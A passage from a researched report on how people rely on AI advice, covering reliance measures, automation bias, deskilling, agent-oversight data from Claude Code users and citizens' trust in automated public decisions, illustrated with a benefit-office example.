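These findings do not show whether people use advice well, and self-reports are only a rough guide even to whether they follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

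One way to measure how people weigh an AI's advice is to count how often they end up agreeing with it. Suppose an official must decide whether to pay or refuse each of 100 claims. She writes down her own answer, sees the system's recommendation and then makes a final decision. Her initial answers are right on 70 claims, and the system's recommendations are right on 80. Both are right on 56 claims, only the system is right on 24, only the official is right on 14, and neither is right on 6. She switches to the correct recommendation in 18 of the 24 cases where only the system is right, and keeps her correct answer in 7 of the 14 where only she is right.

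Raees and Papangelis list eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer. The table shows each sequence for this official, with the label researchers have traditionally given it.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Claims | Traditional label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance |
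| Wrong | Right | Right | 18 | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance |

Her final answer is right on 81 claims and agrees with the system on 87. A colleague with the same first answers might switch equally often but at the wrong moments, accepting the recommendation in 11 of the 24 cases where it would correct him and in all 14 where it would mislead him. He would be right on only 67 claims, fewer than if he had never seen the recommendations, but he would also agree with the system on 87, so a manager who monitored only agreement couldn't tell the two apart.

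The traditional labels are better than a count of agreement, because they take account of whether the advice was correct. But they class all 13 claims on which the official ended up wrong alongside the system as overreliance. On 6 of those she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, think the difference matters, particularly from an ethical point of view, since it is one thing for an AI to talk someone out of a correct decision and another for it to confirm a mistake she would have made anyway. They therefore leave out every case where the first answer and the advice coincide, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

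relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where only the person was right at first

For the official these are 18/24 = 0.75 and 7/14 = 0.50. Together with the number of claims in each group they give her final accuracy, if she never abandons an answer that the system shares:

56 + (0.75 × 24) + (0.50 × 14) = 81

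If she had always recognised who was right, she would have reached 94. The 6 claims that both got wrong would have stayed wrong.

The ratios have to be read together. Someone who switched in three out of four disagreements without looking at the file would have a relative AI reliance of 0.75 and a relative self-reliance of 0.25. In general, the two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, however often they switch. The official's add up to 1.25, so she has some ability to tell the difference. Her colleague's ratios, 0.46 and 0, add up to only 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

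This check changes how Schemmer's own experiment can be read. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. The researchers chose sixteen reviews for each person so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Among participants who received the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. These add up to 1.01, and people who kept their own answer about seven times in ten, whatever the advice, would have produced nearly the same figures. The second figure therefore may not show that people were good at recognising wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues suggest.

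A change in one reliance ratio can be misleading on its own. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case. Participants who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than those who did not. Simply switching to the AI's answer more often could produce both effects, without any improvement in judgement.

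Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the ratios are high enough that the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The official just meets this standard. She got 81 claims right with advice, compared with 70 alone and 80 for the system, although with so few claims her lead of one over the system could easily be luck. Seven claimants still got a wrong decision because she changed a right one, and whether that is acceptable depends on how a wrong refusal affects them compared with a wrong payment. Schemmer's own participants did not meet the standard. Those who saw no explanation were right 54% of the time with advice and 55.5% without it.

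When an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could notice, looking for wrong advice is pointless. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the person then does best by always following the AI if it is better than them on average and always ignoring it if it is worse. The ratios are useful only when people can recognize some of the errors.

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that set out to measure it. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and 10 reported relative AI reliance. Eight used the rate of agreement and eight used the rate of switching, neither of which accounts for whether the advice was correct. Two assessed whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, and in seven the AI was simulated.

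The two ratios are hard to calculate in practice because they require the official's answer before she sees the recommendation. In the benefit office's second year, the recommendation is already on the screen when she opens the file, so there is no record of what she would have decided alone. The council could ask her to write down her own decision first on a sample of files. This would take extra time and might also make her more attached to her own answer.

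### Whether the combination beats the better of the two

The official with advice slightly outperformed the system, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after input from an AI.

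How well people and AI did together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which had the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

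One suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the advice is wrong. The hotel review results fit this. So does Schemmer's experiment with the same kind of task, in which people working alone did only slightly better than chance and seemed hardly able to tell good advice from bad.

Results also differed by task. Decisions between fixed options, such as benefit decisions, showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain that could be due to chance (g = 0.19).

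Comparing the combination with the better of the person and the AI sets a high bar, partly because of chance. If the two are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment probably did so with a little luck, and the combination has to beat that inflated score. This could make the average loss look larger than it is, though it can hardly explain the contrast between 0.46 and −0.54. A council that must have an official decide can't choose the AI alone, so the comparison with people alone may be more relevant to it.

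Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies.

| | Meta-analysis of 2024 | Meta-analysis of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Together, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
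| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The pattern holds, but the ranges overlap, so the loss is not clearly larger than before. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and they may not be typical of the rest.

In 2024, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. That part of the finding now looks less secure, because in the new data generative AI improved people's results by a wide margin when it was better than them, but not when they were better than it.

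AI agents did nearly all the work for the new meta-analysis, from the search to the extraction of figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. A second AI, from another developer, checked the figures from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These are small checks for a set of 420 papers. Because the meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in its studies are also probably a good deal older than the ones people use now.

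In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people corrected wrong AI advice in only about 40% of cases. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. AI assistance raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. However, GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people working with it, while people working with the weaker Llama model were about as accurate as the model alone.

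Both models date from 2024. Stronger models will more often be better than the person they advise, and in such cases the 2024 meta-analysis found that the person and the AI together did worse than the AI alone. People could match the AI by accepting all its advice, but then they would add nothing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Whether a second opinion helps also depends on where it comes from. In the council example, the official's errors were unrelated to the system's, so both were right on 56 claims (70% of 80). When they agreed, they were right on 56 out of 62 claims, or 90%.

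Suppose instead that both rely on the same payroll database, which is sometimes out of date. The official still gets 70 right alone and the system 80, but now they are both right on 65 claims and both wrong on 15. Only the system is right on another 15, and only the official is right on the other 5. Their agreement is now less reliable, because they are right on only 65 of the 80 claims where they agree, or 81%. Each can also correct fewer of the other's errors. If the official handles disagreements exactly as well as before, with ratios of 0.75 and 0.50, she ends up right on about 79 claims, slightly fewer than the system gets right alone.

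A person may draw the wrong conclusion when an AI agrees with her. Kong and colleagues describe the evidence on a question as a collection of cues, some known to the person and some to the AI. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already knows. If she treats the AI's advice as entirely new evidence, she counts the shared cues twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

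Suppose the official and the system are equally well informed, and each alone is 80% sure that a claimant has understated her income. That is odds of 4 to 1. If they had no cues in common, the official could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If they had all their cues in common, the system would have told her nothing, and she should stay at 80%. In between, Kong's model gives each party's log-odds a weight of

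1 / (1 + overlap)

so that with an overlap of one half, each has a weight of two thirds. The combined odds are then about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. An official who multiplied the odds anyway would be 94% sure when she should be 86% sure.

In this example, double counting makes the official too confident but doesn't change her answer, because it inflates both sides equally. It can change the answer when one party has more information than the other. If an AI has a third of the official's cues and no others, the right weight for its advice is zero. Counting it in full gives some of her own evidence extra influence. By Kong's formula, an official who is right 70% of the time alone would then be right about 69% of the time, even though the advice is honest and correct more often than not.

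A more capable AI can make a person less accurate if she gives its advice full weight and more than half of that advice repeats what she already knows, because she then counts more information twice. Giving the AI too little weight protects her from this error, so a council that encouraged its officials to trust the system more could make their decisions worse.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The participants in Kong's data gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, consistent with the general neglect of advice that Logg and colleagues reported. At that weight, the same formula implies that improving the AI could hurt them only if more than about 86% of its evidence repeated theirs. Because the overlap in the data was fairly small, Kong and colleagues could estimate how much people trusted the AI, but could not determine precisely whether people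 counted shared evidence twice. The loss from too little trust was clearer. With the right weight, people using GPT-4o would have gained about 2.6 percentage points, and people using the Llama model almost nothing.

Kong and colleagues conclude that developers could help by training an AI to supply what its users lack, even if the AI became no more accurate overall. A benefit office could apply this idea without retraining its system. It could give the system records that officials have no time to search, such as several years of bank statements, and list the source documents next to each recommendation, so that an official can see when the system has used only the payslip she has already read.

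## What more automation does to human checking

Research on automation mostly finds that people check a system less closely as it gains authority, whereas one would expect them to check it more closely if they trusted it less. When a system works well for a long time, the people supervising it tend to look less carefully, and they may lose the skills they would need to correct it. Much of this research predates today's AI and comes from control rooms and cockpits, but there is newer evidence on doctors and programmers.

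### From rare errors to lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate industrial plants partly because they consider the operators unreliable, yet expect the same operators to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that people can do this properly only if they keep controlling the process themselves, which automation stops them from doing.

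As errors become rarer, people have to do more checking to find each one. Suppose an official in the benefit office signs sixty recommendations a day, and the system is wrong on 3 in 100. She will see about nine errors a week. If the council improves the system until it is wrong on only 1 in 1,000, she will see one about every three weeks. If a thorough check takes six minutes, the average time needed to find an error rises from a little over three hours to 100 hours.

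Her attention is then likely to move elsewhere. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An official who opens a new file every few minutes has more to hold her attention than someone watching a dial, so this limit may not apply to her. But she probably also has phone calls to answer. In their 2010 review of earlier experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention.

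The evidence on attention is less uniform for cars. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that drivers in some studies looked away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, but that the literature as a whole is mixed.

Managers may try to make people pay attention by requiring them to keep a log. Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, the official could sign the form without taking in what it says, so her signature doesn't show that she checked it.

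The official also gets less practice. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and knowledge becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge adds that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so classroom teaching is a poor replacement. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Similarly, an official who joins the benefit office in its fourth year may never have decided an ordinary claim.

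When the system fails, the operator is badly prepared to take over. The case is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than average. Bainbridge notes that someone who has to take over suddenly must also act on very little information, whereas operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training humans.

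If the council bought the system because it weighs more evidence than a person can, even an alert and well-practised official has no better standard to check it against. She can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, which seems too strong for benefit claims, since an official can at least compare a payslip with the income on the screen.

Reliable automation does not always lead to too little checking. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She explains how checking can fail but does not estimate how often it does.

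### Complacency and automation bias

People supervising a reliable system can err through complacency or automation bias. Complacency means checking too little because the system has worked well so far. In the benefit office's first year, for example, a complacent official never opens the unflagged files and so misses a false income declaration in one of them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation against other available evidence. In the second year, an official shows this bias by signing a recommendation to stop a tenant's support after reading a bank statement that shows the tenant is entitled to it.

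In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated complacency from automation bias by varying how an aid failed. Participants first used the aid many times while it worked correctly. When it first failed, it either gave incorrect advice, which can trigger automation bias, or gave no advice when it should have, which exposes complacency.

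In practice the two overlap. If the official signs the wrong recommendation without having opened the bank statement, she has followed the system against the evidence in the file, but only because she didn't look. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model that links both to attention. The difference still matters to a council that wants to fix the problem, because giving officials fewer files might help those who don't look but would do little for someone who looks, sees the contradiction and assumes the system is right.

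### Better routine work, worse recovery

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the effects of more automation by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over a later function, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or if it did more of the same function.

The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and around 0 if there is no consistent direction.

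| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results while the automation worked, but with worse results once it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Workload seemed to fall with more automation, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Awareness fell overall, but it did not change in four of the eleven experiments and improved in two.

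The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared both kinds of system, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay aware of the situation by choosing actions themselves, and that they should keep some part in choosing and acting wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious problem. They doubt that any medium degree of automation gives the benefits without the drawbacks.

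The figure of −0.90 is less secure than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1. A tau of −1 means only that the more automated condition did significantly worse, not that performance collapsed. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis in a reply to another researcher, object more broadly that complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from such data.

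If the finding does carry over to the benefit office, the officials' ability to take over could start to decline between the first and second years, when the system begins to recommend decisions. The change that matters most to claimants comes a year later, when a decision can take effect without a signature. Until then, officials would still be signing everything, so the council would have no obvious reason to worry.

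However, when the system breaks down completely, the official knows that she has to decide for herself, but when one recommendation in a thousand is wrong, she has to notice the error before she can correct it. The meta-analysis provides more evidence on complete breakdowns, though its measure of awareness includes some experiments in which people failed to detect wrong advice.

### Doctors with wrong advice

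Medical studies provide more direct evidence on wrong advice, as well as good evidence that AI can help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who used AI for diagnosis. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. These results cover the whole programme, so they don't show how radiologists behaved on the scans the AI got wrong.

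In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested rating of how suspicious each one was. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a summary from the journal's publisher, RSNA, reports that incorrect suggestions could seriously impair radiologists at every level of expertise. Inexperienced readers were the most susceptible, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced ones.

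*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that gives a sense of how large such effects are. Nine readers checked twenty brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) twice, once with AI and once without. The table shows how often readers rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm.

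| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The false findings greatly changed the inexperienced readers' ratings but did not change those of the very experienced readers. Judging by the numbers, though, each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn expert could have noticeably affected the result. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were affected. Experience probably gives some protection, but neither experiment shows how much.

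Both experiments also differ from clinical practice. In the aneurysm study, the AI marked something harmless on half of the scans, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Readers who noticed this might have become suspicious, so the experiment could understate how easily a usually reliable system misleads people. But nobody's treatment depended on the answer, and a reader who would order a second scan in real life may instead have raised her rating by a point.

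Some ways of counting automation bias can exaggerate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted any response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias. That count includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI, which Schemmer and colleagues exclude from their measure of reliance.

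People sometimes change their answer after seeing an AI's output because it helped them notice something, rather than because they deferred to it. When the trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their rating of a mammogram, the reasons they gave were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing their attention to something they had overlooked and trusting the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason. Most studies would not detect this change in confidence because the doctor's answer stays the same, but a more confident doctor may be less inclined to ask a colleague.

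Sánchez also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. This looks like complacency, since the AI gave no wrong finding to follow. It could also be automation bias if the readers took the lack of a finding as evidence that the scan was clear.

Language models seem to mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. This alone doesn't show how much harm the advice did. The difference between doctors who receive wrong advice and doctors who receive correct advice includes the benefit of the correct advice, so measuring the harm requires a third group that gets no advice.

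Another trial in the same review suggests that doctors can also trust AI too little. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it would have scored much higher if they had accepted all its answers. Doctors can apparently follow bad advice from a language model in one setting and get little out of good advice in another. The evidence is thin, because this was the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found.

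### Working without the AI again

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for loss of skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies. The AI points out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Sánchez reports that in examinations without AI, this share fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before the doctors started using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

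The result is worrying, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the drop as a signal that needs confirmation and says the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. A doctor used to a system that points at suspicious tissue may look less carefully when it is switched off, even if she can still recognise an adenoma as well as before. The difference matters to a hospital because attention might return within days of a warning, while lost skill would take practice to rebuild. The two detection rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

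In a randomised trial with 685 patients, however, AI raised the adenoma detection rate during colonoscopy from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital gained 14.4 percentage points when it used AI and lost 6 when it didn't, it would find fewer adenomas overall than if it had never used AI only if the AI was unavailable for more than about 70% of examinations. This calculation is rough because the two studies started from very different detection rates. It also doesn't account for fairness to patients examined when the AI is unavailable.

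### Programmers who stop approving each step

The experiments so far gave people an AI with a fixed amount of autonomy, but users of AI agents can often choose how much to allow. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes what users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, do as they gain experience. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can also turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

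People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two findings together as a change in how users check the agent's work, though the first alone would suggest growing complacency. New users approve each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This makes sense for programming, where reading every small edit is slow and a programmer can often learn more by running the finished program.

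It is also consistent with figures from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. One would expect fewer interventions if there was less to correct.

But more interruptions don't prove better checking, because a user who approves each action can refuse a faulty one instead of interrupting. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 15 of every 100 turns. A new user refuses the faulty action in 7 of these and interrupts in 5 more, so she catches 12 errors. A year later she approves every action automatically and catches only the 9 errors she interrupts. Her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but she catches fewer errors. If she had instead approved actions without reading them in her first weeks, she would have caught only 5 errors then, and her checking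 would have improved. Anthropic's two rates are consistent with both cases.

Many interruptions have little to do with errors. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. More frequent interruptions could therefore reflect impatience as well as vigilance.

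The data also don't show that individual people changed. The analysis of experience covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so someone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Heavy users like this may have been more willing to approve automatically from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input. Because manual approval is the default, some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from people discovering the setting.

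Anthropic found a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents with its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. The reason may again be practical, since nobody can approve every step of a task that has thousands. But if complex tasks also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong, people are less involved where their involvement might matter more. The percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

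Checking less can be sensible even if people miss a larger share of the errors. Suppose the benefit office's old system made 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and officials caught 60% of them, so 20 reached claimants. The new system makes 10 errors in 1,000, and officials, who now mostly skim, catch only one, so nine reach claimants. The share of errors caught has fallen from 60% to 10%, but the average claimant is better off. Reduced checking would be harder to justify if all nine errors fell on tenants with unusual leases, or if the system suddenly got worse after an update and nobody was looking closely enough to notice.

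Researchers can't tell sensible monitoring from lost vigilance unless they know which errors people had a chance to catch. One way to know is to plant errors. A council, for example, could insert a few files with known mistakes among the recommendations and count how many the officials catch. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures, because operators would then stop trusting the system. Telling officials afterwards which mistakes were planted might limit the loss of trust, but they might also start treating every odd recommendation as a test.

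Programmers can check automated work more easily than benefit officials can. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. It adds that where checking takes as much expertise as doing the work, the shift away from step-by-step approval may be slower or look different. A wrongly stopped rent payment produces no error message, so the tenant will often be the first to notice it.

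## Citizens' trust in automated decisions by public bodies

A tenant whose rent support stops by mistake cannot take her claim to another council, whereas a patient who distrusts a doctor's use of AI may want to change doctors, as Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*. The tenant did not choose the system. She sees only what it does to her own claim, which tells her little about how often it is right, but she can see more clearly how the office treats her.

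### What a claimant can judge

Distributive fairness concerns who gets what, while procedural fairness concerns how an authority reaches its decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, cite earlier research showing that people who consider a public body's procedures fair are more likely to see it as legitimate and to obey the law. This is partly because people expect a fair procedure to produce more accurate decisions, but they also care about the procedure for its own sake.

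Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured procedural fairness with seven questions, including whether people can express their views, whether the process is free of bias and whether someone can correct a wrong decision. A tenant facing a benefit cut, for example, has a voice if she can explain her unusual lease before the benefit office decides. She has reasons if the letter states which document led to the cut. An appeal lets her get a wrong decision changed, and an identifiable official has to answer for it.

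The level of automation doesn't determine whether an office listens to claimants, gives reasons or says who is responsible. The fully automated office of year four could ask every claimant for her side of the story, explain each cut and name the manager responsible for the system. An official in year two could sign a letter that gives no reasons and then ignore the claimant's reply.

Many of the experiments on citizens measure perceived fairness, legitimacy or preference, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust. A tenant, for example, may think a procedure is fair and still expect it to make a mistake about her lease.

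### How much of the decision a human makes

*In AI we trust?* (Ingrams, Kaufmann and Jacobs, 2021) reports a survey experiment about tax audits. Participants associated AI-led decisions with less red tape than human-led ones, but considered them less trustworthy. A tax office that uses AI this way could therefore make its service more convenient but lose trust. Participants also associated highly complex tasks with more red tape, whether a human or an AI led them.

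Starke and Lünich (2020) compared AI and human decision-makers in German public administration. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, participants saw AI as less legitimate overall, but more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. They consistently considered fully autonomous decisions illegitimate.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach made finer distinctions between the roles a human can play. They gave 1,598 American online workers descriptions of how a public body decides where to send police patrols, which pupils to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three decisions, and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7.

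| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human sees the algorithm's prediction and always makes her own analysis too | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human has the final say but usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

Participants rated a human who used an algorithm but did her own analysis as fairer than a human working alone, so fairness ratings did not fall steadily as the algorithm's share of the decision grew. They saw no significant difference in fairness between a human working alone and one who mostly followed the algorithm. The fully automated procedure was rated lowest, but still above the scale's midpoint of 4 and only 0.56 points below the highest rating.

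Beliefs about accuracy partly explain why participants preferred the thorough human with an algorithm, but not why they disliked full automation. Participants thought the algorithm alone was about as accurate as the human alone, yet considered it less fair.

In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment on redistributing money, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human as the decision-maker. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports a sample of over 200 people from the UK and Germany. Concerns about human bias did not drive the choice. Yet participants rated the human's decisions more favourably than the algorithm's, and their ratings depended mainly on their own financial interest and their ideas of fairness. A public body that consulted people only before introducing such a system would miss their later dissatisfaction.

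Attitudes to the algorithm also depend on the human it would replace. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021) in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few black officers. They also cite a study by Marcinkowski and others (2020) in which students thought a university's algorithm would make fairer and less biased admissions decisions than a committee. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees considered full automation fairer than a human for simple tasks and less fair for complex ones that are difficult to quantify. The council might therefore meet little resistance if it automated claims from tenants with a regular salary, and much more if it automated claims from the self-employed.

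Two smaller studies found no effect of the human's role. In *Balancing automation and discretion* (2026), 43 people used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity document and apply for social housing. They dealt with AI alone, AI supervised by a human, or a human advised by AI. The groups did not differ significantly on any questionnaire measure, but with about fourteen people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. In interviews, participants said they wanted human involvement that was meaningful rather than symbolic.

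Yurrita and colleagues had 267 participants read about a bank customer whose loan application had failed. In half the versions, a bank employee reviewed the case when the algorithm's confidence in its prediction was too low. This review had no detectable effect on how fair participants found the process, and the data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it did. Further analysis suggested that participants saw the process with the employee as slightly less consistent and more prone to bias. A bank is not a public body, but some claimants might also worry that an official would treat them differently from their neighbours.

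Human involvement can also make it less clear who is responsible. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly in job applications. One would have accepted a decision from either a human or a machine but didn't trust a mixture, because nobody had defined the human's role or which of the two had priority. Another said trust in a system was linked to trust in the people who use it. Seven interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that adding an official helps less if the claimant doesn't know what the official does.

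### Reasons and appeals

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether transparency makes automated decisions seem more trustworthy. Participants read about either a denied visa application, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. Explaining the decision had a stronger effect on trust than giving the public access to the algorithm. Explanations also partly improved trust in the human decision-maker. But the effects were not robust across the two scenarios.

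Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*, repeated the experiment in China. Explanations again increased trust, especially where officials had more discretion, but access to the algorithm also mattered.

The content of an explanation considerably affects how fair people find a decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed official letters to 4,250 people in Germany, quota-matched to the population by age, gender and education. The letters concerned a refugee's request to move to another city, a daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Each letter either had a human's signature or was unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

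| What the letter says | Human decision | Automated decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision follows the "applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| The general criteria for such decisions | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have led to a different result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| The criteria, and what caused this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

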